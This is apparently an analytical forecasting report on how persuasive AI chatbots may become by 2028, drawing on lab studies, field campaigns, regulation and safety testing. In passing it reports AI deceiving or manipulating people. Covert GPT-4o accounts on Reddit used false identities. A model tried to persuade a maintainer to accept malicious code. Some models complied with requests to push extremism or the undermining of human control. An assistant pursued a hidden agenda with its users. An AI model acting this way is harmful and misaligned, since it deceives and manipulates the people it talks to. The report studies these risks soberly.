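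About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to donate. The AI's lead over the canvassers was no longer detectable. It had fallen from 14.7p to 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p, so at least two-thirds of it had probably gone. But the charity kept the original donations. Fading matters only if the persuader wants people to act again, so for a one-off action the last number in the formula is 1.

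Repeated conversations might make a persuasive effect last longer, and a chatbot that people return to out of attachment would have many chances to persuade them again. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate or people get tired of it.

### Should the effects already be visible?

Tadepalli argued in November 2026 that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we would see the results, and we don't. He limits the argument to political and social media persuasion. His evidence from that year's American midterm elections is the least convincing part. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans, who did about 90% of the spending, lost badly. Polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas he would have expected a late swing towards the party using more AI.

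But the laboratory results he sets out to test come mostly from conversations, not adverts, and they give little reason to expect that a video advert will persuade more people because AI made it. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the adverts.

The polls couldn't have detected the effect of chatbots either. Even if 1% of voters had completed a chat and a fifth of those had switched parties, which is a generous assumption, only 0.2% of votes would have changed. That would move the gap between the parties by 0.4 points, a tenth of the polling error.

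Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence is better. OpenAI's first report on the subject covered five operations that used ChatGPT, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli explains the gap between laboratory and real-world effects by calling experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have already agreed to pay attention. These operations fit that explanation, since they mostly failed before persuasion could begin.

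His further suggestion that people who volunteer for these studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly seems doubtful. People join paid survey sites for the money, so joining is weak evidence of how firmly they oppose a particular tax. Pay also doesn't fully explain why they keep talking. Participants in the Levers study could leave after two turns and still be paid, yet they stayed for an average of seven. It may be much harder to get people to start a conversation than to continue one.

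Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, made a more cautious case in September 2026. He accepts the laboratory results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is harder. He expects these obstacles to limit both bad uses and good ones, such as a chatbot that helps people quit smoking.

The cost estimate he cites supports his point about attention. A chatbot's words cost almost nothing, but once the cost of reaching people is included, a campaign saves only about a quarter to a half per persuaded voter. Most of the remaining cost is presumably the price of attention. A more persuasive model would spread that price over more persuaded voters but wouldn't lower it.

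His claim about existing opinions is weaker. Nearly half of the AI's opponents in the contest changed sides within about 15 minutes, so opinions on policy can change substantially. Preferences between presidential candidates moved much less, and most of the change in policy opinions disappeared within months. His claim therefore holds up better for elections and lasting change than for someone's opinion of a policy at the end of a chat.

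### Effects that are small, new or hidden

One of three obvious replies to Tadepalli and Simon is that real effects may be too small to detect. This is true, and low engagement makes them much harder to detect in a field trial. Suppose a chatbot raises turnout by 5 percentage points among people who talk to it, but only 1% of the voters who are sent its texts do so. Turnout would then differ by only 0.05 percentage points between voters who were sent the texts and voters who weren't. The trial would need about 16 million people in each group to detect that difference, by the sample-size formula used earlier with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome.

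A better design would wait until people reply and then randomly assign them to the persuasive chatbot or a neutral one. The trial would need about 1,600 people in each group, which would take 320,000 texts if 1% of recipients engaged. Vector Political alone had several times as many conversations in the first half of 2026, so a willing campaign could run the trial. It would measure the effect on people who chose to talk without being paid, which is the most important number missing from the formula.

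This reply is a weak defence of AI's influence, though, because an effect too small to see among millions of voters can decide only very close elections. The reply does mean that we can infer almost nothing about how persuasive each conversation was from the lack of a swing in the midterms.

Another reply is that campaigns have barely started. Convos, an AI texting company, launched in 2025 and worked with 10 campaigns that year. By July 2026 it had reached roughly half of its target of more than 100, according to NPR. That fivefold rise in a year is much larger than any plausible growth in the effect per conversation, so reach could easily drive most of the growth in influence up to 2028. But engagement may fall as more campaigns join in. One voter in Cleveland, who sometimes received five political texts a day, told NPR that they made her feel "super, super annoyed". The argument that the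 technology is new is also weaker for influence operations, which have used ChatGPT since at least 2024.

The last reply is that the most effective users keep quiet. Santalucia said that clients avoid publicity, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how voters would react. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* warns that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not become known until 2027 or later. It cites Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which seemed to be neglecting data while it was working with Cambridge Analytica, a firm that exploited voters' social media data.

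That precedent shows that campaigns can hide their methods, but it isn't evidence that those methods work. Secrecy is a reason to be less certain about whether AI's influence in 2026 is large or small, but it shouldn't excuse a lack of evidence indefinitely. If another year of leaks, lawsuits and campaign memoirs reveals no effective covert use, Tadepalli's case will be stronger.

### Where attention is already available

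Linch reports that researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts did better than 98% of the forum's users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that the same model wrote for a similar task, it reached only about the 78th percentile. The model thus did better on the real forum than in the laboratory, the opposite of what Tadepalli found elsewhere.

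The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. An ordinary experiment wouldn't allow this deception, but an unscrupulous persuader would use it. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash, so the result deserves less weight than a published trial. It is still good evidence that AI persuasion can work outside the laboratory once it has someone's attention. But people on that forum have asked for an argument, so the trial doesn't show whether AI can win the attention of people who aren't interested.

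Some targets have to read a persuader's messages because it is their job. AISI lists reports of state-linked actors using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers. It also describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In both cases, the persuader needs to convince only one recruiter or maintainer, who reads such messages every day. Engagement is therefore close to 100%, and the outcome depends mostly on how persuasive the conversation is. AISI cautions that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is, but small gains in persuasiveness would be most likely to matter with targets like these.

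## Judging what could cap, slow or speed the growth

The estimates so far assume that AI persuasion will keep growing roughly as it has. Growth would slow if there is a limit to how much one conversation can persuade people, if people learn to give less weight to what chatbots say, or if companies and governments restrict them. It could speed up if companies train models on what makes people buy. Some of these factors would affect the experiment used to settle the 2028 forecast, while others would affect only AI's influence outside the laboratory.

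### How much room opinions have to move

Someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can move at most 10 points towards it. In the contest with human persuaders, AI's lead was 8.7 pp for people at the lower quartile of initial agreement (a quarter of participants agreed less than they did) and 3.7 pp for people at the upper quartile. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this may partly reflect how little room the second group had left to move. Knowledge of the issue made less difference, with AI leading by 7.0 pp among people who knew less and 5.4 pp among those who knew more.

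Opposition doesn't seem to be much of a barrier in itself, since 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. Some of them probably started near the midpoint and might have switched sides anyway, but far fewer opponents switched after talking to a human.

A rough calculation shows how much growth might slow as people near the top of the scale. Suppose people start at 50 on average, and each improvement in the models closes the same share of the remaining distance to 100. When the persuasive effect was 10 pp, 40 points remained, and at 14 pp, 36 remain, so growth would slow to 36/40, or 90%, of its earlier rate. If that earlier rate was 1.2 pp a year, the slowdown would make the effect about 0.2 pp smaller by the end of 2028.

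The real limit is surely lower than 100, because some people won't change their minds on some subjects. If no conversation could move the average by more than 20 pp, the remaining room would have shrunk from 10 points to 6. Growth would drop to about 0.7 pp a year, lowering the end-of-2028 figure by roughly 1 pp. The Levers study's estimate of 26.5 pp for opponents suggests that their limit is above 20 pp, but supporters pull the average down. Deducting about 0.3 pp seems reasonable, with 1 pp as the pessimistic case.

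### Could AI go far beyond the best humans?

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI can greatly exceed the best human persuaders and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future. He means, for example, an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not one that finds a form of words that hijacks the mind. He also counts changing what people expect others to do as persuasion, as when a general joins a coup because he believes all the other generals will.

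*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) describes one way this could happen. It starts from the idea that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. A persuader who knows what many people want can arrange deals among them and take a cut, much as a financial market maker profits from standing ready to buy and sell shares.

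Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradeable. He gave senators seats they valued more than their old ones, and gained great power even though many of them disliked and distrusted him. An AI could search through far more possible deals than Johnson. Binder concludes that honest persuasion alone sets a minimum for what AI could achieve, and that this minimum is probably well above human level for a sufficiently intelligent model.

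This is a good reason to doubt that there is a low limit on what AI can get people to do. A deal can work without fooling anyone, and a person's prior beliefs matter less when the offer is good. But Johnson had committee seats to hand out, and an AI would need something comparable to offer. It would also need to know what many people want, and personal agents with access to inboxes and calendars might learn some of this. The argument has little bearing on how far a chatbot can shift someone's opinion of a bypass, because the chatbot has no deal to offer there.

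The argument that AI's persuasiveness has a limit rests mainly on people's limited attention and existing beliefs. Simon and Tadepalli both make this argument. Hackenburg and colleagues partly agree, even though their experiments are the best evidence of AI's persuasive power. They write that both factors have historically constrained lasting changes of opinion at scale, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either.

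*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people stayed partly anchored to their initial convictions even after repeated exposure to AI arguments. The more susceptible people tended to trust AI more and to be more agreeable and extraverted. But the "only" in the title seems too strong as a general claim. In the contest, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 overlapping groups by demographic, political and psychological traits, and AI was clearly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them.

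A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that superhuman persuasion may come comparatively late, because natural selection has optimised the human mind for persuasion much more than for mathematics. The contributor is unsure, since language models already seem somewhat persuasive. The contest with debaters also suggests a weakness in the argument, because evolution shaped people to persuade each other by talking, whereas the AI won largely by writing nearly 300 words in under a second.

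Neither side has measured a ceiling. The largest laboratory effects are about 14 pp, and nothing in that evidence suggests that the best models have stopped improving. The sceptics' evidence is mostly about how many people a persuader can reach and how long the effect lasts, and both could stay low while the effect per conversation keeps rising. Linch accepts much of this evidence. He notes that laboratory results have mostly not affected the real world, and that people in persuasion-heavy industries use language models about as much as other white-collar workers and much less than software engineers. If AI could already outsell good salespeople in their normal work, their employers would probably have noticed and used it more.

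Linch's argument is therefore a reason to raise the top of the forecast range by perhaps 2 percentage points without raising the central estimate. He also now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated. If full automation came before 2028, past growth rates would be a poor guide to persuasion, and the top of the range should be higher still.

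### Do people discount AI when they know it is AI?

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI than when they thought they were talking to a person. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view.

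Pilot studies suggested a reason. People considered AI harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought its position was fixed in its code, so they saw little point in arguing with it. They may argue harder about a serious subject, such as immigration, than about when to exercise. Still, ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which conversations with AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not participants thought they were talking to a human.

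Labels on written messages don't seem to help people resist persuasion either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label naming an AI or human author believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their attitudes.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, and only the notice people saw differed.

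| What people saw | Average rise in support (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions to argue for the policy and hide that aim | 6.3 points |

The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, at least 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. After statistical adjustment, the label is unlikely to have changed persuasion by more than about 2 points in either direction.

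Revealing the chatbot's purpose reduced the rise by 6.8 points after the same adjustment (interval 4.4 to 9.2), with no clear difference between supporters and opponents. This may be more than half of the true persuasive effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no group with a neutral chat, so the figures in the table include any change in people's answers that would have happened without persuasion. If that change was 2 points, revealing the purpose cut the persuasive effect from 10.6 to 4.3 points, or by about 60%.

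A real campaign's notice might work less well. Participants read that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal, which would make most people suspicious. A campaign would presumably drop that order before publishing its instructions. People may also stop paying attention to such notices after seeing many of them. But a notice could also work better outside the laboratory, because some people would read it and leave, whereas participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages.

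Disclosure is unlikely to affect the experiment that settles the 2028 forecast, because researchers usually hide the persuasive aim until the end. If they revealed the aim in advance, the result could be about 7 percentage points lower. An AI label alone should make no difference.

Resistance could also grow as people get to know chatbots better. Science News reports that people familiar with how AI models work are less susceptible to their persuasion. But almost everyone in the July 2026 experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and support still rose by more than 12 points. Familiarity might reduce the effect by 0 to 0.5 percentage points by the end of 2028.

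People can't discount influence they don't notice. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86% of participants followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision. This suggests that asking people whether AI influenced them is a poor way to find out. The 86% doesn't show that Claude misled anyone, because following advice is often sensible.

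### What companies refuse and what they test

Developers could slow the growth by training their models not to persuade. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests whether models will try to persuade people to do things such as join a terrorist group. In August 2025, even the most cautious model in its tests tried in about a quarter of clearly harmful cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models in February 2026 and found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried. They also refused 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or the undermining of human control, which earlier models had almost never refused.

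Google's Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, complied with almost every harmful request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its compliance rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, and to about 25% when they set the model to reason more before answering. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero however much they reasoned. Companies can evidently build models that refuse harmful requests on extreme topics, but a new release can refuse less often than the one before it.

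These refusals shouldn't affect the 2028 forecast, because the experiment would use ordinary policy issues, and the models in the contest argued about those when told to. Rules about accuracy could matter more. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, but they were much worse at promoting conspiracies when told to give only accurate information.

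Most policies have accurate arguments on both sides, so the loss there should be smaller. If more careful models made a quarter fewer claims per conversation, the relationship between claims and persuasion in the contest implies a cost of about

2.6 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 1.1 pp.

Models might instead learn to check facts without making fewer claims, and would then lose almost no persuasiveness. A deduction of 0.3 percentage points is a reasonable compromise.

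Company safety frameworks set out which capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. These frameworks have treated persuasion inconsistently. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to measures such as usage rules. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

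A threshold can slow a company down only if the company's tests can detect growth in persuasiveness. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to manipulate than earlier models but said it had seen no evidence that the model was more successful at it. In the same tests, the odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the newer model really is more persuasive. The data weakly support this, and Google's statement provides little reassurance.

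### What the law restricts

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans inferring people's emotions from biometric data, such as their face or voice, in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. This kind of notice made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

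A chatbot could stay within all these rules and still be very persuasive. Accurate arguments for a new tax would hardly count as manipulation likely to cause significant harm. Inferring from someone's typed words that they are frightened uses no biometric data. The EU's separate regulation on political advertising comes closer to the disclosure that worked, because it requires adverts to carry their sponsor's name and an explanation of how they target people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that it doesn't govern AI chatbots, and propose it as a model for rules that would.

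California and China have focused on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is an AI if users could reasonably think it is human, and to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and forbid services designed to make users dependent. Such rules might reduce how many conversations people have with companions, but they don't limit how persuasive each conversation can be.

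These laws are unlikely to change the result of a text experiment on policy opinions, so their effect on the 2028 forecast is about zero. They could limit body sensing, especially at work, and persuasion by AI companions more. A law requiring campaigns to disclose a chatbot's purpose could halve the effect of each conversation if campaigns complied honestly.

### Training on sales and engagement

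A company that sells through its assistant has a reason to make it persuasive and a record of which conversations ended in a purchase. The Levers study trained the reward model that picked its replies on 56,283 conversations. A company whose assistant has a million shopping conversations a day would collect that many in about 80 minutes.

That method made frontier models only 0.63 percentage points more persuasive. More data might increase that gain, but training a model to sell shoes may not make it much better at changing opinions about taxes, since the petition experiments found little relation between changing people's attitudes and getting them to act.

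Training on engagement could make models more or less persuasive. Gausen argues that optimising models for people's short-term preferences may select features that seem beneficial at first but harm users' wellbeing in the long term. A model that learns to agree with everyone will be worse at changing minds. But changes in post-training have also produced large gains in persuasion that no company has explained, such as the 3.5 pp gap between two versions of GPT-4o. Engagement incentives might add 0.5 pp to the 2028 result, with a plausible range from −0.5 to 3 pp. This estimate allows for the chance that no frontier developer trains on persuasive outcomes.

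### Advertising inside assistants

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said they would not influence its answers. If companies keep to such promises, adverts beside a conversation are much like those beside search results. Letting sponsors influence the answers would be a far bigger change, and users might not notice. Jacob Teeny, who studies the psychology of persuasion at Northwestern University, gave Science News the example of someone who asks about dinner and is told that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

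Covert persuasion by an assistant would be weak in each conversation but would reach people who already use it. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, an everyday assistant with a hidden agenda moved its users by about 1.1 points on average, counting those who never encountered the topic. A text campaign that gets 1% of recipients into a conversation with an effect of 12.9 percentage points moves the average recipient by 0.13 points. The assistant's effect per person targeted was about eight times as large.

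Advertising inside assistants would give a lot of power to the companies that run them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that, even if rival campaigns had equally good models, the suppliers could influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Such advertising would leave the 2028 forecast unchanged, because it affects whom a model reaches and on whose behalf. Outside the laboratory, it could matter more than any plausible improvement in the models' arguments.

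### Cheap models that anyone can tune

The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), which announced the Levers results, highlighted very small, widely available models. Persuasion training had raised the persuasive effect of one that can run on a laptop to about 9 percentage points. People who run such a model themselves don't need a company's permission, so refusals by OpenAI or Anthropic reduce persuasion by their own models more than they reduce total persuasion.

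A shortage of data on which conversations change minds may limit the growth. AISI does not let Hackenburg and colleagues share most of the contest's transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with changes of opinion could be used to train persuasive models. Campaigns that hold tens of thousands of text conversations with voters could collect similar data, but they would need to ask voters' opinions before and after each conversation.

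Tuned open models do not directly affect the 2028 forecast, which counts only frontier models, but they could greatly increase the number of people and groups able to persuade at close to frontier level.

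## Choosing indicators and making a numerical forecast

The 2028 forecast comes true only if a frontier model with personal data and emotional skill moves opinion by at least 18 percentage points (pp) and beats its plain version by at least 3 pp. To estimate the probability of that, a forecaster needs to combine the estimates for each driver in one calculation. The forecaster also needs to know which results before 2028 should change the probability, and by how much.

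### What makes a good indicator

Researchers should be able to measure an indicator the same way each time, and it should be hard to game. If a developer knew that a persuasion test always covered the same ten policies, it could train a model on those ten and get a high score without making the model more persuasive on other topics. Testers can prevent this by keeping some of the policies secret.

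A reading is informative only if it is much more likely when AI persuasion is growing than when it isn't. Fraud losses are a poor indicator by this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts predicted the losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many respondents named AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, as a main cause. But the median expert expected losses to more than double even with slow progress, so a large rise wouldn't show that AI had become much better at deceiving people.

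A fixed test on successive models comes closest to meeting all these conditions. Researchers would keep the instructions, the kind of participants, the neutral chat and one old model the same. If people became more resistant to chatbots, the old model's effect would probably fall too, so the gap between it and the new model would still show how far models had improved.

If the best model improves by 1.2 pp a year, such a test needs about 4,400 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting one year's progress, again assuming that final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Comparing models released two years apart takes only about 1,100 people per model, so a team with a modest budget should test every second year.

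The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is well placed to run it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems and notes that their persuasive capabilities have increased. The report covers models released up to October 2025, and AISI asks readers not to treat it as a forecast.

### Ten indicators to watch

The thresholds in this table are judgement calls. They apply to models available at the end of 2027, a year before the forecast falls due.

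| Indicator | Latest value | Reading that would confirm growth | Reading that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test repeated on successive models | 13.9 pp, the AI average in late 2025 | New model beats one from two years earlier by 2 pp or more | Lead below 0.5 pp |
| Slowed AI against expert humans | Level with coached debaters (−1.7 to 1.6 pp) | AI leads by 3 pp or more | AI still within 1 pp |
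| Gain from personalisation with real chat histories | No usable estimate; 0.43 pp with stated opinions and demographics | 2 pp or more above the same model with somebody else's history | Below 0.5 pp |
| Accuracy at inferring concealed facts | 57% for the best frontier model, 74% after fine-tuning | 65% or more without fine-tuning | 59% or less |
| Gain from voice over text, in trials of more than 1,000 people | No usable estimate | 2 pp or more | Zero or a loss |
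| Interaction between personal data and emotional skill | No usable estimate | 1.5 pp or more | Zero or below |
| Share of the effect left after six months | 14% after 5 to 10 months, or roughly 18% at six | 30% or more | 10% or less |
| Unpaid time in persuasive chats | 0.5–2% of people texted exchange ten or more texts | 5% or more | Below 0.5% |
| Effect on actions in field trials, among people who reply | No usable estimate | 5 pp or more | Below 1 pp |
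| Campaign cost per persuaded voter | $48–75, compared with $100 by traditional methods | Below $30 | $75 or more |

A result should barely change the forecast if it falls between the two thresholds or if its margin of error covers both.

The list includes the slowed AI because it can show whether reading time will limit growth in persuasiveness. In the expert contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its whole lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human speed. If a newer model wins under the same handicap, it has probably learned to choose better arguments or present them more convincingly, and those skills could keep improving even when people have no time to read more. Recruiting elite debaters every two years would be expensive, so researchers could use an older slowed model as the opponent.

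Accuracy at inferring concealed facts is the weakest of the ten indicators. It is easy to measure, but a model that can guess someone's job won't necessarily persuade them better. A rise to 65% would be a reason to run the trial with chat histories, but shouldn't add much to the forecast by itself.

Field trials and the time people spend talking to AI without being paid are the most important indicators of influence outside the laboratory. Campaigns and AI companies hold most of the data on unpaid conversations and have reasons to publish only their successes. A figure from a company that sells persuasion should therefore count for less than one from a preregistered trial.

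### How published forecasts have fared

The best-documented forecast about AI persuasion was never resolved. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would rate any of its models "High" for persuasion risk by the end of 2025, up from "Medium". The median forecast was 40%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The survey had 421 respondents, but every question was optional, so fewer may have answered this one.

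Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions and scores them, answered the same question in early 2025:

- Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* showed 40%, from eight forecasters.
- A version contributed by a Harvard student group, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2025), closed on 17 February 2025 at 41%, from ten.
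- A listing in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* showed 52%, from eleven, after moving 12 points in a week.

With so few forecasters, one or two people changing their minds could explain a move of that size. The agreement around 40% isn't strong evidence either, since some of the forecasters had probably seen the survey.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stopped tracking persuasion that April, so AI Digest said the question would resolve as ambiguous. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. A company's rating of its own models is a poor basis for a long-term forecast, because the company can stop publishing it and because it depends on what the company chooses to report. Epoch AI found that some respondents had lowered their cybersecurity forecasts because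 they expected developers to be reluctant to publish high scores.

The same survey's other questions indicate how far to trust such forecasts. The median forecasts for two tests of AI ability, in mathematics and machine-learning research, were almost exactly right. Respondents did worse on effects in the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Because one forecast was too low and the other too high, they don't suggest a simple correction. They are a good reason to use wide ranges when forecasting real-world influence.

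A less formal prediction, in the July 2025 Levers preprint, did better. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that AI might come to exceed even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information almost instantly. The contest that began three months later found that it did, and the results from the slowed AI supported their explanation. They attached no probability, and the same group ran the test, but they predicted both the result and the reason for it. Sam Altman's 2023 prediction of "superhuman persuasion" was less specific, because he didn't define the term. Linch's claim that AI could soon greatly exceed the best human persuaders would also be easier to check with a number and a date.

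Expert surveys have covered people's exposure to AI more than its persuasiveness. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts on how widely people would use AI. The median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship daily by 2030. That forecast can't be judged yet, and it doesn't imply that the companions would try to persuade anyone.

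### A forecast for text conversation

The main quantity to forecast is the best frontier model's total persuasive effect, compared with a neutral chat, when it uses both personal data and emotional skill.

The forecast starts from 13.9 pp, AI's average in the first two experiments of the contest. This is in the middle of the 12 to 16 pp range that Gausen gave for frontier models in December 2025. The median conversation in those experiments took place in about November 2025, so the figure dates from then. An experiment published by the end of 2028 would probably test models from the middle of that year, which leaves about two and a half years for growth.

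The starting point needs two corrections. First, it is an average across several models, while the forecast concerns the best one. The best of the four commercial models in the last Levers experiment beat the average by 1.8 pp, but some of that was probably luck, so adding 1.5 pp is reasonable. Second, the debaters had chosen the contest's issues because they expected to argue them persuasively. An ordinary set of issues might lower the effect by about 2 pp, which makes the net correction −0.5 pp.

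The ceiling then lowers the forecast. The limited room on the opinion scale subtracts about 0.3 pp, and limited reading time could subtract more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the number of claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effects in conversations with company-trained models. Scale and algorithms should add 3 pp by mid-2028. If three-quarters of that came from extra claims, those claims would add about 2.3 pp, but people have time to read only enough of them to add about 2 pp, so the forecast falls by another 0.3 pp. With the fastest growth in the range, limited reading time would lower the forecast by about 2.3 pp.

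| Step | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI average in the contest | 13.9 pp | |
| Best model, ordinary issues | −0.5 | −3 to 2 |
| Scale and algorithms, over 2.5 years | +3.0 | 0.5 to 5.8 |
| Training on sales and engagement | +0.5 | −0.5 to 3 |
| Personal data | +1.0 | 0 to 3 |
| Emotional skill | +0.5 | −1 to 2 |
| Interaction between personal data and emotional skill | 0 | −1 to 1.5 |
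| More careful use of facts | −0.3 | −1.1 to 0 |
| Familiarity with chatbots | −0.2 | −0.5 to 0 |
| Ceiling | −0.6 | −3.3 to 0 |
| **Effect in 2028** | **17.3 pp** | **12 to 25 pp** |

Adding up all the low ends would give 4 pp, and adding up all the high ends would give 31 pp. Neither total is at all likely, because the errors would have to fall in the same direction nine times. If the errors are roughly independent, the usual method is to square each distance from the central estimate, add the squares and take the square root. For the high ends this gives

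√(2.5² + 2.8² + 2.5² + 2² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 5.4 pp,

and for the low ends about 5.1 pp. The range would then be roughly 12 to 23 pp. The top rises to 25 pp to allow for Linch's argument that AI could go far beyond the best humans. If each range in the table has about a 90% chance of containing the truth, so does the total.

The probabilities below are original judgements based on that calculation. No survey or market produced them.

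| Effect in the deciding experiment | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 14 pp | 15% |
| 14 to 18 pp | 45% |
| 18 to 22 pp | 30% |
| 22 pp or more | 10% |

The effect is therefore much more likely than not to grow, but the chance that it reaches 18 pp or more is only 40%. The measured effect rose from 10.6 pp in spring 2025 to 13.9 pp by about November, but the two figures come from different tests, so the rise reflects changes in prompts, issues and conversation length as well as progress in the models. That makes a straight-line extrapolation, which would give nearly 30 pp by mid-2028, unreliable.

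A stronger objection is that the largest item in the table, the 3 pp from scale and algorithms, relies on a slope that didn't clearly hold among commercial models. If we used the slope measured for those models, scale and algorithms would add only about 0.5 pp. The central estimate would fall to about 15 pp, and the chance of reaching 18 pp to roughly one in five.

The required gain over the plain version is less likely. The chance of measuring a gain of 3 pp or more is about 20%, because the central estimates for personal data, emotional skill and their interaction add up to only 1.5 pp. If the two conditions were independent, the chance of meeting both would be 40% × 20% = 8%. But a system that gains 3 pp from these features is also more likely to reach 18 pp, so the joint probability is higher, at about 15%.

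All these probabilities assume that someone runs a qualifying experiment. The chance of that is perhaps 40%, because the experiment needs three large groups.

### A forecast for influence outside the laboratory

Suppose a campaign texts voters. If 1% of them complete a chat, the chat has an effect of 13.9 pp, and 39% of that effect is left a month later, the average shift among everyone texted is

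0.01 × 13.9 × 0.39 ≈ 0.05 pp.

With the central estimate for 2028, it would be 0.07 percentage points. Engagement is so uncertain that anything from 0.01 to 0.2 percentage points is plausible. The calculation also assumes that unpaid people respond as paid participants do.

A field trial could settle a better forecasting question: by 31 December 2028, will a preregistered trial in a live political or charity campaign find that a persuasive chatbot increased the share of people who took a recorded action, such as voting or donating, by at least 5 percentage points compared with a neutral chatbot? The trial must randomly assign at least 1,600 people to each group, all of them unpaid and all having replied to a message before assignment.

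There is perhaps a 45% chance that someone publishes such a trial. A campaign could afford it, but many campaigns prefer to keep their methods private. If a trial does appear, there is about a 35% chance that it finds an effect of 5 pp or more. The petition chats had effects well above that, but signing a petition takes a few seconds, while voting takes a trip to a polling station and donating costs money. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 16% chance that the answer is yes. These figures are also this report's own judgements, and they deserve less confidence than the laboratory forecast because there is so little field data.

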